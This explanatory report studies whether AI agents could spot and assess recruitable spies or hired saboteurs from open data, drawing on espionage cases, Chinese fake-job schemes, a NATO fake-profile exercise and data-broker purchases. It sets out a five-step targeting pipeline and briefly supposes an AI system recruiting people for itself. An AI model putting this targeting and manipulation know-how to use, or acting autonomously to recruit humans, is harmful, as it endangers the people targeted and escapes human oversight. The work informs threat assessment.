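# Can AI agents find recruitable people from open data?

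## How states find people to recruit, and what an AI agent would have to do

Human intelligence is information that a government obtains from people, rather than from intercepted messages or satellite pictures. Some of it comes from spies, who hold a position of trust and secretly pass on what the position lets them see. Intelligence services look for people who can get the information they want and may have a reason to hand it over, such as debt, a grudge against an employer, or sympathy with the other side. *Targeting* means finding and assessing possible recruits before anyone approaches them.

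During the Cold War, targeting depended on information from officers, informants and hidden microphones. People now put a good deal of similar information online themselves, in CVs, posts and photographs. Language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can read this text in bulk, and newer systems can also run searches and open web pages on their own. It is not yet known whether they could find recruitable people that way. A *recruitable person* is someone who would agree to work for the recruiter if asked. Nobody can know that for certain until somebody asks, which makes all the evidence on the question harder to interpret.

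### The recruitment cycle

Burkett's *An Alternative Framework for Agent Recruitment*, a 2013 article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, describes a cycle of six steps. (Intelligence officers call the person they recruit an agent. This report says "recruit" to avoid confusion with AI agents.) An officer starts by *spotting* people who could meet a need set by analysts or policymakers. In *assessing*, the officer judges whether a person has the placement and access to supply the information, and considers the person's motives, weaknesses and fitness for the work. In *developing*, the officer gets to know the person, looks harder at the same factors and explores whether the person would respond to a first request for information. In *recruiting*, the officer asks outright. The officer then trains the recruit and begins *handling*, which means meeting the recruit to set tasks and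 hear reports. Finally, the officer passes the recruit to a colleague or breaks off contact.

Spotting and assessing are the stages that matter here, because an officer can do much of both without meeting the person. In Burkett's account, though, assessment begins before contact and continues throughout the developing stage, so a search through records could at best do the first part of it. Intelligence services have long wanted that part done well. Instructors at the Office of Strategic Services, the CIA's wartime forerunner, told students to get full information about a person's interests, weaknesses, religion and politics before approaching him, and to leave themselves a way out in case he refused.

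When a service assesses potential recruits, it wants to know "who has access to the secrets sought", what might move them to spy, and whether they suit clandestine work (Cunliffe 2023, *Cyber-enabled tradecraft and contemporary espionage*). An outsider can judge access much better than motive or suitability, because access depends mostly on a person's job, and a CV or a staff list may be enough to establish it. Judging motive means guessing at a person's state of mind. Suitability is harder still, because it requires predicting how a person will behave under strain. Burkett points out that a recruit has to keep performing in the job that gives the access while meeting an officer in secret, and that some burn out or simply stop.

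People with access to sensitive information also tend to share less online, because governments restrict what they may post. Cunliffe notes that Russia forbids servicemen to post photographs or write about the military while on duty, though junior soldiers seem to break the rule often. So public information is probably scarcest on the people an intelligence service would most like to recruit.

### Why people spy: MICE and its critics

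Intelligence officers use the acronym MICE for recruits' motives, which stands for money, ideology, coercion (or compromise, which usually means blackmail) and ego. *The Psychology of Espionage* tentatively credits the list to a memoir by Stanislav Levchenko, a KGB major who defected to the United States in 1979.

Money is the motive most officers think of first, and data on caught spies supports this view. Burkett cites a study of 104 Americans caught spying between 1947 and 1989. Of those active in the first 32 years of that period, 47 percent said they did it for money, compared with 74 percent of those exposed in the 1980s. The Swedish Defence Research Agency studied 70 people convicted of espionage in Europe between 2008 and 2024. Science Norway's *How spies are recruited in Europe* reports that their motives fitted MICE and that more than half had taken payment, though people who took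 payment did not necessarily spy for the money. The researchers used open sources and interviews with prosecutors and journalists, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Espionage in Europe becomes more complex*.

Ideology can keep someone spying for years without pay. Ana Montes, an analyst at the US Defense Intelligence Agency, spied for Cuba for more than 16 years and drew only her government salary. Burkett writes that CIA trainers think poorly of coercion because a person under threat does just enough to avoid punishment and may turn on the intelligence officer. Ego covers both pride and grievance, such as that of a military officer passed over for promotion or a diplomat who feels mistreated.

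All of this describes people who spied and got caught. It doesn't show how many others with similar debts or grudges would have refused, which anyone searching for recruits would badly need to know.

Burkett has a different complaint about MICE, which he thinks has outlived its usefulness because it reduces people to a weakness and encourages officers to look for ways to control them. His main example is Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington in 1985 to sell information for $50,000 and stave off bankruptcy. Ames meant to do it once. Victor Cherkashin, the KGB's counterintelligence chief at the embassy, paid him, made no threats, and told him that the KGB cared above all about his safety, which it could protect only if it knew who might give him away. Ames wrote out a list of virtually every CIA source in the Soviet Union. He first approached the Soviets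 because of debt, but Burkett attributes his continued spying to Cherkashin's skill.

Burkett proposes replacing MICE with RASCLS, six principles of persuasion from the psychologist Robert Cialdini: reciprocation, authority, scarcity, commitment and consistency, liking, and social proof (taking cues from what others do). The experiments behind them come from general social psychology, and Burkett applies them to spies by rereading known cases, which is more an informed argument than a test. RASCLS also covers what the recruiter does once the two are talking, whereas MICE describes the recruit.

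Burkett's criticism matters more for a search through data than for a human officer. If the willingness to spy grows partly out of the relationship, some of what makes a person recruitable doesn't exist yet at the time of the search, so the search can't find it. But Ames had money trouble before he started spying. A searcher who knew about it would have had a sensible reason to look at him more closely, even if they couldn't predict what he would do.

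### Insiders and disposable operatives

Ames and Montes were *insiders*, whom their recruiters valued for their access to secrets. Access to computer systems or guarded places can also make someone an insider. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, European security services have also had to deal with *disposable operatives*, whom an intelligence service hires remotely for one or a few tasks and whose arrest does it little harm. Euronews (2025) describes people recruited over social media, for small sums, to photograph military infrastructure, start fires or spray provocative graffiti. The Swedish Security Service describes recruits who receive instructions for single acts through social platforms. The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism in The Hague (ICCT, 2026) reports 151 known cases in Russia's campaign of attacks and plots in Europe between February 2022 and February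 2026.

A source in a German security agency called such people "cheap, fast and safe" in *‘Make a Molotov Cocktail’*, an investigation by OCCRP, a network of reporters who cover organised crime. They often don't know whether they are working for criminals or for a secret service. Jamestown Foundation's *Sweden’s SÄPO Reports that Russia is Evolving Sabotage Tactics* notes that losing one of them does Moscow little harm, because someone who has done a single job knows little about the wider operation.

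The term "disposable" is somewhat overstated. In *Mapping Russia's covert low-level agent networks in Europe*, Schuurman (2026) analysed 145 of these operatives and found that more than a third took part in several operations and over a quarter worked in several countries. An earlier draft, covering 127 people, was titled *Russia's disposable agents*; the published version uses *Russia's low-level agents* instead.

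Hiring someone to set a fire takes far less targeting than recruiting an insider. Access hardly matters, because a great many people can walk up to a warehouse. Suitability matters less, because a recruit who fails or gets arrested is easy to replace. The fee may be enough of a motive, and the recruiter can find out who wants it by making the offer. Recruiters still do some selection. Hans Jakob Schindler writes in the Counter Extremism Project's *Low-level agents in Germany* (2025) that they identify most of these people through Russia-friendly Telegram channels where they have voiced pro-Russian views. But those people have already gathered in one place and made their views known. Finding the one disaffected engineer in a defence ministry is much harder, and a method that can find people to set fires might well fail to find that engineer.

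### Three routes to a recruit

An intelligence service can find recruits by picking a person out of records and approaching them (selection from data), making an offer to many people and sorting those who answer (advertisement), or waiting for volunteers. Cunliffe mentions fake job websites that the CIA used to lure Iranian candidates across the border, which is advertisement aimed at insiders. Offers of paid errands on Telegram are also advertisement, but with lower standards for who is accepted.

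Intelligence agencies use advertising to encourage people to volunteer. According to *Poking the Bear*, a commentary from the London defence institute RUSI, the CIA has released three videos that appeal to Russians disillusioned with their government, and it told reporters that the first two campaigns drew more than 2.1 million views. That figure doesn't show how many people were recruited, and the CIA has an interest in calling the campaigns a success. The CIA and SIS, Britain's foreign intelligence service, also have contact forms on their websites. Roman Ushakov, an officer in Russia's interior ministry, contacted the CIA through its website in 2009 and offered the identities of around a dozen officers of the FSB, Russia's domestic security service.

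Volunteers account for a large part of the known successes. According to Cunliffe, the few sources Western services ran inside Cold War Moscow were mainly volunteers. The Washington Times (2008) reported that, of 11 American espionage cases since 2000 in a study by Katherine Herbig, nine began with a volunteer and two with a recruiter, though Herbig thought 11 cases were too few to establish a trend. Volunteers can also save a service time. Engelsberg Ideas' *The art of agent-running* contrasts walk-ins, who may offer to spy straight away, with candidates whom an officer has to lead toward recruitment over a long period.

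Volunteers still have to be checked. A volunteer may be a "dangle", a plant from the other side's counterintelligence, and CIA headquarters at first refused to let its Moscow officers meet Adolf Tolkachev, who became one of its best-known Soviet sources. Software could plausibly help tell real volunteers from plants. But advertisement and volunteering both rest on *self-selection*, meaning that recruits identify themselves and so supply the evidence of motive that a searcher would otherwise have to infer. The case of a spy who walked into an embassy therefore shows that recruitable people exist, but it is very little help in judging whether anyone could have found him beforehand.

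### The task for a language-model agent

*Open data* is information that anyone can read publicly or buy legally. It includes posts, CVs, public registers and the files of *data brokers*, companies that collect and sell records about people. *Open-source intelligence*, or OSINT, is intelligence that an analyst produces from open data. David Gioe, a former CIA officer whom Cunliffe quotes, says that looking through Facebook and LinkedIn can yield personal details that might once have taken "weeks or even months of personal meetings to elicit".

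A *language-model agent* is a language model that plans steps and uses tools, such as search and a browser, to finish a task. Unlike a chatbot, which answers the question it is given, an agent can run a search, read what it finds, decide what to look for next and continue until it has a result. Some people in the intelligence world, including contributors to *The Digital Case Officer*, a 2025 report from the think tank SCSP, already expect intelligence services to use such systems for targeting.

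No published study appears to have put an agent through the whole job, from an open search to a person who says yes. Researchers have tested pieces of it, and the job divides into five steps that one can test more or less separately:

1. Collect facts about a person or a group, such as employer, post and family. An experimenter can compare the result with the truth, so this is the easiest step to score.
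2. Link accounts. People may complain about work or admit to debts under a pseudonym, and a recruiter can use that only after tying the account to a name and a job. This is *de-anonymisation*.
3. Infer motives. *Attribute inference* means estimating something a person has not stated, such as income or political belief, from what he has written or done. A correct inference still leaves a gap, since someone can be in debt and have no inclination to spy.
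4. Rank candidates by access, motive and suitability together. Two measures apply here: *recall*, the share of the recruitable people whom the method finds, and *precision*, the share of the people it flags who really are recruitable.
5. Confirm by contact, which means asking, or at least starting the conversation that leads to asking.

Mistakes carry forward from one step to the next, so good results on a single step don't show that the whole process works. Suppose, for illustration, that collecting, linking and inferring were each right for 80% of people, and that the errors were independent. All three would then be right for only about half the people (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51), before any ranking began.

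Researchers can't ethically test the contact step by inviting people to betray their country, so they have to use milder substitutes, such as whether a person opens the link in a tailored message. Without answers to real recruitment attempts, nobody can properly score a ranking of candidates either. Researchers can check that the people at the top have the right jobs and appear to have debts, but not that they would agree to be recruited.

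### With a state behind it, and without

A state's intelligence service would have secret files to draw on as well as open data. In the breach of the US Office of Personnel Management, which Cunliffe dates to 2014, Chinese intelligence obtained a huge number of personal records. Michelle Van Cleave, a former head of US counterintelligence, said the breach gave China a roster of most if not all government employees and contractors with access to classified information. A service can also break into a person's phone. GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, has had staff befriend targets online under false identities, and a leaked report shows that they could use intercepted communications and intelligence from SIS officers on the ground. Secret methods also fail. Only a fraction of the CIA's bugging operations in the Cold War produced anything meaningful.

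A service also has officers who can spend years cultivating someone, correcting their first impression at each meeting. The alternative is what officers call a five-minute pitch, a proposal with no prior cultivation. Cherkashin judged that such pitches put great psychological pressure on the target and often failed. An agent that worked for a service could therefore be wrong quite often and still be useful, because it would only need to produce a list worth a closer look. People with better information could then discard most of the names.

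An AI system acting without an intelligence service, whether for a criminal group or for itself, would have only open data and whatever it could learn from exchanging messages. It would discover a wrong choice only when the approach failed, possibly because the person had gone to the police. So, as an outsider, I'd expect it to have a more realistic chance of recruiting disposable operatives, since a task and a fee can replace most of the assessment.

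Writers disagree about how far prior information can replace cultivation, even for intelligence services. Cunliffe cites Grey's argument that recruiters now know so much in advance that they can speed up the pitch and expect more success. Cunliffe thinks this is optimistic for Moscow and Beijing, where counterintelligence watches online contact closely. An approach there is dangerous unless the recruiter already trusts the target, and few safe ways to build that trust remain. His argument depends on that surveillance. He accepts that officers can make better use of the internet elsewhere, and a recruiter looking for people in an open society would face much less of this problem.

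## Court records and official warnings: how recruits were found

### Dickson Yeo's search

Jun Wei Yeo, also known as Dickson Yeo, spent four or five years looking, much of the time online, for Americans who could supply Chinese intelligence with information. In 2015, while he was a doctoral student in Singapore, he gave a talk in Beijing and met people who claimed to represent Chinese think tanks. They offered him money for political reports. He later understood that at least four of them were intelligence officers. This account comes from the US Justice Department's *Statement of Offense*, the facts Yeo and the prosecutors agreed on when he pleaded guilty in July 2020 to acting as an illegal agent of a foreign power.

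In or around 2018, one of the officers told Yeo to set up a fake consulting company and advertise jobs under its name. More than 400 people sent CVs. Yeo told investigators that 90 percent of the CVs, or about 360, came from US military and government personnel with security clearances, which allow access to secret material. The Justice Department's press release on the plea, *Singaporean National Pleads Guilty to Acting in the United States*, states the 90 percent figure as fact, but the court paper attributes it to Yeo, and neither document describes any check. Yeo passed on the CVs that he thought would interest one of the officers.

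He also searched a professional networking site himself, looking for people whose CVs and job descriptions suggested that they had valuable information. After he contacted some of them, the site began recommending others, and he checked the new recommendations almost every day. He called the algorithm relentless and said that checking it felt almost like an addiction. An ordinary recommendation system was already finding some potential recruits for him. Nobody has published how well it worked. The Justice Department doesn't disclose how many recommendations led to someone useful, or whether any of the three recruits it describes came from one.

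Yeo could learn little about a target's motives from a CV. His Chinese contacts gave him a list of things to ask, including whether the target was unhappy at work, had money troubles, had children to support and got on well with Yeo. He seems to have learned the answers by talking to people. In about 2015, he spotted his first recruit on the networking site, a civilian working with the US Air Force on the F-35B aircraft, who confided that he had financial troubles. In 2018 or 2019, he spotted a State Department employee on the same site, who told him that he was dissatisfied at work and short of money. The third recruit, an Army officer at the Pentagon, had answered the fake company's advertisement. Yeo met him several times in the United States, and the officer told him that his tours in Afghanistan had traumatised him.

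Yeo therefore knew these men's jobs before he contacted them, and learned about their troubles afterwards. A language model that could detect debt or resentment in public posts would do part of what Yeo did in conversation. It isn't known whether any of the three had written publicly about his troubles, so nobody can tell whether such a model would have found them.

"Recruited" also means less here than it usually does in espionage. All three men wrote reports, which Yeo said were for clients in Asia. The Army officer earned at least $2,000 for a paper on how an American withdrawal from Afghanistan would affect China. The State Department employee earned $1,000 or $2,000 for a report on a serving cabinet member, and he worried that his employers would find out and he would lose his pension. In November 2019 Yeo flew back to the United States, planning to tell the Army officer who he really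 worked for and ask him for classified information. Law enforcement officers stopped Yeo at the airport and later arrested him. He never asked the officer, so we don't know whether the officer would have agreed.

### Advertisements for people with clearances

Intelligence agencies of the Five Eyes (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) believe that Chinese military intelligence now routinely works this way. They described the steps in a June 2026 bulletin, the FBI's *Safeguarding Our Secrets*. Recruiters pose as consultancies, think tanks or human resources firms and advertise for foreign policy or defence analysts. They rank the CVs they receive by how likely each applicant is to have access to sensitive information, then start contacting people. A successful candidate writes a trial report on a topic such as China's relations with another country. The recruiter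 then says that the client needs more privileged material. Recruiters pay from a few hundred to several thousand dollars a report.

The ranking step is the part of the bulletin closest to work that one might give an AI agent. A language model could probably sort CVs by likely access without much trouble, but the agencies don't mention AI or specify whether a person or a program does the ranking. The step is also easier than it looks, because everyone on the list has applied, which shows that they want paid work and are willing to write about their field for a company they don't know.

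The agencies also warn academics, journalists, freelance writers and think tank staff, who may have no clearance. Their unclassified knowledge can be useful when combined with more sensitive reporting. This makes the pool of possible recruits much larger and lowers the standard a recruit has to meet. It also means many applicants could help a recruiter without breaking any law or feeling that they had betrayed anyone.

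Some recruiters go after people who haven't applied. A Naval Criminal Investigative Service document, which CNN reviewed in 2025, described at least one foreign intelligence officer telling a recruit to create a company profile on LinkedIn, post a job and pursue federal employees who had marked themselves "open to work", according to Lybrand, in *FBI seizes over a dozen websites*. That label is open data, so the recruiter doesn't have to infer that an employee is looking for work. It hints at motive as well as access, since someone who needs a job may need money, but the hint is weak because plenty of contented people look for jobs.

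On 10 June 2026 the FBI seized 13 websites belonging to fake consulting firms and non-profits. According to the Justice Department, the operators created the first site in November 2023 and drew in applicants with job postings for current or former government and military employees. The sworn FBI affidavit supporting the seizure lists seven unnamed recruits. Recruiters asked them for papers on subjects such as US-China relations and pressed them for inside information. Lybrand reports that it is unclear whether any classified material changed hands. The operation may have recruited more than seven people, since an affidavit needs only enough examples to persuade a judge.

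According to Tucker (2026), in *FBI seizes 13 websites that officials say were used by China*, the FBI learned about the sites largely from people who found the offers suspicious and reported them. Some had noticed that the company paid in cryptocurrency or through an unusual online service. An advertisement that hundreds of people answer will eventually reach someone who calls the FBI. A recruiter who studied one engineer for months and then wrote only to him would leave far fewer witnesses. Careful selection from data could therefore be more common than the known cases suggest, though the records can't establish that it happens at all.

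### Lesser's domains and CNN's interviews

Max Lesser, an analyst at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a national security think tank in Washington, has found many more such sites. In March 2025 he identified a network of companies that seemed to be advertising to federal workers who had just lost their jobs. One of the network's advertisements showed more than 200 applications, according to Reuters' *Shadowy China network trying to lure fired US govt workers, shows research*. Reuters could not establish that the companies were linked to the Chinese government or had recruited any former federal workers.

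Lesser later counted more than 100 websites in a wider network. Nextgov/FCW's *Now accepting applications — for classified intel* (2026) describes a spreadsheet in which he labelled the sites that seemed to be for recruiting current and former US federal staff, so the count includes other sites too. He found some with Chinese registrations and Chinese language packs in their administrative software. He told Nextgov/FCW that there was no clear indication of how well the sites had worked, but he thought similar tactics were getting through to people because the 2025 prosecutions described the same methods.

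Nextgov/FCW reviewed those prosecutions and found at least five cases that year in which the Justice Department accused current or former government personnel of passing sensitive information to foreign intelligence services, mainly China's. In nearly all of them, the first contact was online. There were typically one or two such cases in each of the three previous years. The increase could reflect more spying or more effort to prosecute it. Several of the alleged offences began in 2024 or earlier, before the mass federal layoffs that Lesser thinks recruiters are exploiting.

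For a further report in November 2026, CNN interviewed 12 people who had dealt with suspect companies, according to NDTV's *Chinese Spies Using Fake Jobs On LinkedIn To Get US Government Information*. CNN also analysed the websites' code and found several more sites that copied the style and content of those the FBI had seized, according to *Китайски шпиони използват фалшиви обяви за работа* in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa. Most of the domains Lesser exposed had stayed online for months afterwards, though many have since gone down.

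The supposed Malaysian think tank that paid Wes Bryant $1,200 for a research paper probably chose him for his job rather than for a grievance. Bryant, a former Air Force master sergeant interviewed by CNN, worked in a Pentagon office that tried to reduce harm to civilians in military operations. He says the Pentagon forced him to resign in the spring of 2025 after he criticised cuts to the office in the media, and he told CNN that he was already full of anger about how his country had treated him. But the think tank first approached him in January 2025, according to RedState's *Suspected Chinese Spy Network May Run Far Deeper Than FBI's June Takedown* (2026), months before he resigned, so the resignation can't have been the reason. His former colleagues also told him that the think tank did not exist and that other employees had received similar approaches.

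Bryant's paper contained only public information. Researchers at Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto group that investigates digital threats, think the organisation is probably connected to China but have not definitively linked it to the Chinese government.

Two other direct approaches seem to have depended on the person's job. FDD's *FBI Web Domain Seizures Highlight China’s Virtual Espionage Strategy* (2026), citing a New York Times report, describes a man who claimed to be a Singaporean business consultant and offered a staff member of the US House committee on the Chinese Communist Party $10,000 for information about the committee's work. One of the firms in Lesser's research asked a former senior State Department official for a paid analysis of American plans for Venezuela, weeks before the United States captured the country's president. "They knew their target well here," the official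 told Nextgov/FCW. The recruiter could have learned from the official's career history that they understood Venezuela policy. Neither account includes evidence that the recruiter knew anything about the person's debts, politics or state of mind.

China denies the allegations. A spokesperson for its embassy in Washington called the June claims "entirely fabricated", The American Bazaar reports, and the embassy accused its critics of vilifying China when CNN published its investigation. The people who ran the 13 sites have also denied that any foreign government was involved. The FBI believes that they acted "wittingly or unwittingly" for the Chinese government, so even on its account they may not have known. The evidence of Chinese direction is strongest for Yeo, who admitted it. For Lesser's sites, it rests on technical traces and a resemblance to earlier operations.

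### What the recruiters used AI for

The Justice Department lists AI-generated photographs among the methods behind the 13 sites, and Lybrand adds AI-generated videos. Many of the supposed employees had AI-generated faces. For others, the operators used photographs of real people without their knowledge. In July 2026, Lesser found that four suspicious consulting sites, all registered that year, used Lovable, a service that builds websites with AI (FDD, *Suspicious Firms Still Seek Professionals With Military and Government Experience*, 2026). He adds that the evidence doesn't firmly tie the four to Chinese intelligence. NDTV, describing the CNN investigation, also reports that AI helped the companies create professional-looking websites.

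These are all ways of making a fake employer look real. None of the accounts describes AI deciding whom to approach. Roman Rozhavsky, who heads the FBI's counterintelligence division, did claim that Chinese services use "AI, professional networking sites, and online payment platforms to target Americans". But "target" may just mean "approach", and elsewhere in the statement he refers only to AI-generated content for tricking, recruiting or coercing people.

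The fronts were often carelessly made. One company's staff were named after characters in the comedy film *Anchorman*. One of the four newer sites listed telephone numbers that regulators reserve for film and television, along with "recent" publications dated months in the future. Operators who don't check such things are probably trying to put up many sites cheaply, and AI helps with that. Applicants who looked closely would have noticed, so those who went on to write reports may have been less careful or more in need of the money.

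The lack of public reports of recruiters using AI to choose people is only weak evidence that they don't. It mostly reflects which parts of an operation outsiders can see. Anyone who visits a fake company's website can examine its photographs, but investigators can see how the operators picked their targets only if they obtain the operators' files or question them, as they questioned Yeo. Yeo did his searching before capable chatbots existed, and the public record has nothing as detailed on a recruiter who has worked since.

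### Volunteers and recruits among American spies

*The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947* (Herbig, 2017) provides evidence on how often foreign intelligence services found their spies, by any method. Herbig used published sources to study 209 Americans who committed espionage or related offences up to 2015. She did this for PERSEREC, a US Defense Department centre that studies the trustworthiness of personnel. She grouped people by the period in which they began and, for 207 of them, recorded whether they had volunteered or been recruited.

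| How they began | 1947–1979 | 1980–1989 | 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteered | 34 (51%) | 47 (64%) | 39 (59%) |
| A foreign intelligence service recruited them | 26 (39%) | 15 (20%) | 16 (24%) |
| A friend or relative recruited them | 7 (10%) | 12 (16%) | 11 (17%) |

Over the whole period, foreign services recruited 57 of the 207, or a little over a quarter. Those are the only cases in which a service's own targeting could have found the person. Friends and relatives who recruited someone did not need to search for them. Jim Nicholson, for example, a CIA officer imprisoned for selling secrets to Russia, used prison visits to train his son Nathan to contact the Russians for him and collect money he claimed they owed him.

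Even among the 57, an intelligence service may have met its recruit by chance. Herbig describes how Tai-Shen Kuo, a businessman who worked for Chinese intelligence, was looking for a source with a high clearance and knowledge of weapons policy on Taiwan. In 2006 he met Gregg Bergersen, a Pentagon weapons analyst, at a party. Bergersen was thinking of retiring and hoped for a well-paid consulting job, and Kuo told him he was setting up a defence consulting firm that would need partners. Kuo took him to restaurants and to Las Vegas and paid for his gambling. Bergersen believed the information he gave Kuo was going to Taiwan. Kuo already knew what kind of job his source had to have, but he needed to befriend Bergersen to learn what he wanted.

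The FBI has sometimes searched for people who might spy for another country, and one of its cases is the closest example here of the full process, from online traces to agreement. Robert Hoffman spent 20 years in the US Navy working with submarine sensors. Shortly before he retired in 2011, he went to Belarus, hoping to see some women he had met in Bahrain. He described the trip on social media and made the unlikely claim that he had visited the country's president. The FBI took an interest, and an undercover agent answered his online advertisement for companionship and went on several dates with him. The FBI then sent him a letter purporting to be from a Russian called Vladimir, and within hours Hoffman agreed to help. He later said that he needed money and liked the thrill.

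Hoffman's posts were open data, and he did agree when approached. But the FBI also knew what he had worked on and that he was ignoring security rules, and its agent courted him for five months. Herbig's study includes him because he agreed. Any sailors with odd travel plans who refused similar FBI approaches would not be in a database of offenders, so this one success can't show how often a guess based on such posts would be right.

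Motives are harder to count than routes. Money was the most common motive in every period. Herbig gives it as a motive for 41 percent of those who began before 1980, 45 percent of those who began in the 1980s and 28 percent of those who began later. Divided loyalties (attachment to another country or cause) came second in the latest group, at 22 percent. In another count in the same study, 30 of that group's 67 people, or 45 percent, had divided loyalties as a motive, so the figures depend heavily on how one counts people with several motives. In the same group, 68 percent received no payment. Some were caught too early to earn anything, and others didn't want money. A search limited to people in debt would miss many of them.

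Money can also matter for what it represents. Aldrich Ames, who first sold secrets to pay his debts, later explained that he cared about having money because it meant he was not a failure. Herbig also cites a psychiatrist who interviewed three spies and concluded that fear of failure usually lay beneath the wish for money. Three interviews are suggestive at most, but they illustrate how a data file could record a fact such as a large debt without showing what the debt means to the person who owes it.

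A CV is also an imperfect guide to a person's access. In the group that began after 1990, 44 percent held no current clearance when they offended. Some worked through a spouse or friend who had access, some passed on unclassified information, and ten people across the whole study relied on memories from earlier jobs. A recruiter who selected only current clearance holders would miss all of these people.

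Like the Chinese cases, Herbig's numbers cover only people whom the authorities caught. Volunteers may be easier to catch, because many of them walk into or telephone an embassy that the FBI is watching. If so, the true share of recruits in the latest group is higher than 41 percent. Skilled spies may never appear in the data. The share who lasted five years or more fell from 37 percent in the first group to 18 percent in the last, which Herbig calls heartening for counterespionage. Some of the fall could be because a person who began in 2008 and was still undetected in 2015 couldn't be in the data. The mix of offences has also changed. Classic espionage, which means passing controlled national security information to a foreign government, made up 95 percent of the cases from the 1980s and 78 percent of the later ones, because the authorities have come to treat leaks, illegal exports and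 other offences as related crimes.

The data also end in 2015, around the time Yeo began. Online job advertisements have since made it much easier to reach people with clearances. The 2025 prosecutions may be an early sign that recruits are becoming a larger share, but five cases are too few to tell.

### Disposable operatives

The two datasets on Russia's hired operatives in Europe also consist of cases that came to light. Schuurman's covers 145 people, and the ICCT's covers 151 attacks and plots. Russia denies organising sabotage in Europe, and much of what the public knows about such cases comes from prosecutors and security services, who have reasons to emphasise foreign involvement. Still, recruits were generally found in a fairly consistent way, through an open offer of a paid errand, often in a messaging channel whose members already favour Russia. Israel has also prosecuted citizens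 for paid errands that Iranian contacts allegedly offered them online.

Targeting in these cases can be little more than choosing the channel. So an AI agent that could write a convincing offer and sort the replies could do most of the job of recruiting, even if it couldn't pick anyone out of a population.

LB.ua reports that in December 2026 Anait Khoperiia, acting head of the Ukrainian government's Center for Countering Disinformation, claimed that Russian services now approach chosen individuals when they recruit Ukrainians online. If she is right, even the recruiters who need the least information about a person have started to gather it. But she gives no figures, and the examples fit more than one explanation.

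She lists teenagers, people in difficult circumstances, soldiers, workers in critical infrastructure, and people with ties to Russia or the occupied territories as possible targets. These groups cover a large part of the country's population. She also says that recruiters have no typical target. That could fit careful selection, since a service might pick one man for the unit he serves in and another because he is desperate. It could also fit recruiters writing to almost everyone and reporting back on whoever responded.

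Some recruiters pose as police or as officers of the SBU, Ukraine's security service. They frighten people with forged summonses or invented criminal cases, then offer to make the trouble go away in return for an act of sabotage. The threat feels personal to whoever receives it, but a recruiter could send much the same message to thousands of people using only their names and telephone numbers. The method also relies less on finding the right person beforehand, because a recruiter can create fear on the spot, whereas one who relies on sympathy for Russia has to find someone who already feels it. Burkett's CIA trainers disliked coercion because a frightened recruit does only the minimum, but that is enough for a recruiter who wants one fire.

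The strongest example is a soldier in the Donetsk region who, according to the Center, fell for a "honey trap" after someone sent him AI-generated photographs of women. He had valuable access, so the recruiter may well have chosen him. It's equally possible that the photographs went to many men and a soldier happened to reply. The Center doesn't say which, and it mentions AI only as a way to gain trust, along with fake profiles that imitate real people. The operators of the Chinese consulting sites used AI in a similar way.

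A proper test of Khoperiia's claim would require the first messages that recruiters sent, including those that people ignored. Accurate private details about the recipients would suggest that recruiters had researched them beforehand, while identical text sent to hundreds of strangers would suggest that they hadn't. The Center asks Ukrainians to save screenshots of suspicious conversations and report them to the SBU or the police, so the Ukrainian authorities may already hold such a collection, but they haven't published an analysis of it. The public evidence so far suggests that recruiters learn fairly little before contact. Those looking for insiders usually know a person's job from a CV or career history, but those hiring disposable operatives may know only that someone belongs to a particular channel, and sometimes not even that.

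## Trials by researchers who bought or gathered data on soldiers

### Playing the enemy in a NATO exercise

In the summer of 2018, researchers from the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga, which studies propaganda and online influence, played the enemy in a military exercise in a NATO country. They tested how much open data they could collect on the participants and whether they could use it to make soldiers leave their positions or neglect their duties. *The Current Digital Arena and Its Risks to Serving Military Personnel* (Bay and Biteniece, 2019) reports that the team collected the data and succeeded in using it to influence soldiers' behavior in this way.

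The researchers prepared for three to four weeks. They set up bait pages about the exercise on Facebook, advertised them and ran closed groups for interested people. They created several false profiles, four of which impersonated real members of the armed forces. When soldiers joined a group, the researchers looked them up in public sources, watched their social media accounts and started conversations with them.

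The researchers identified every member of certain units, found the exact locations of several battalions and learned about troop movements. Once they had found one member of a unit, Facebook's suggested-friends feature made it easy to find the rest, much as a networking site's recommendations helped Dickson Yeo. The soldiers they talked to directly revealed more than their accounts did, and all of them gave away telephone numbers, email addresses and pictures of equipment.

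Bay and Biteniece don't say how many soldiers the team identified or what the trial cost. Press accounts report 150 soldiers and $60. The $60 paid for targeted Facebook advertising, according to the World Economic Forum's *This NATO experiment used fake Facebook accounts to trick soldiers* (2019), so it leaves out weeks of staff time. An AI agent might now do some of the staff's work, but people did that work in the 2018 trial, so its results don't show how well an agent would do it.

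At least two soldiers left their posts to meet a woman the researchers had invented on the dating app Tinder, according to the American broadcaster VOA. That is a serious lapse during an exercise, but the soldiers hadn't agreed to work for a foreign power and might well have refused if asked. Bay and Biteniece withhold their exact methods and how well they worked for security reasons. Outsiders can't work out a success rate without knowing how many soldiers ignored the messages or grew suspicious.

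The trial is also weak evidence on selection. The soldiers who joined the closed groups had come forward themselves, and the published account doesn't describe any attempt to pick out those with debts or grudges. The researchers needed people who were in the exercise and would talk to a stranger, who are much easier to find than a potential spy.

Facebook and the armed forces both noticed some of the team's activity. Within two hours, Facebook suspended pages that imitated the armed forces' official page, and it shut the bait pages after two weeks. Three of the four profiles impersonating real people lasted a day or less, but the closed groups and one invented profile stayed up. The armed forces reported several of the fakes and once circulated a warning about a page. Such a warning could have exposed a real operation, as tip-offs to the FBI exposed the fake consulting sites.

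### Buying records on American troops

Researchers at Duke University bought data on American servicemembers from brokers for a year-long study funded by the US Military Academy at West Point. *Data Brokers and the Sale of Data on U.S. Military Personnel* (Sherman, Barton and colleagues, 2023) examines what brokers sell about servicemembers and how carefully they check the buyer.

The team contacted 12 American brokers from a newly registered US web domain. On calls, the researchers gave only their first names and said, truthfully, that they were doing market research. They mentioned Duke only if someone asked. Three brokers sold them data, and all three did so again when the team approached them from a .asia domain with an internet address in Singapore. The researchers bought eight files with nearly 50,000 records for a little over $10,000. They paid between 12 and 32 cents a record, and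 one broker advertised one cent a record for very large orders.

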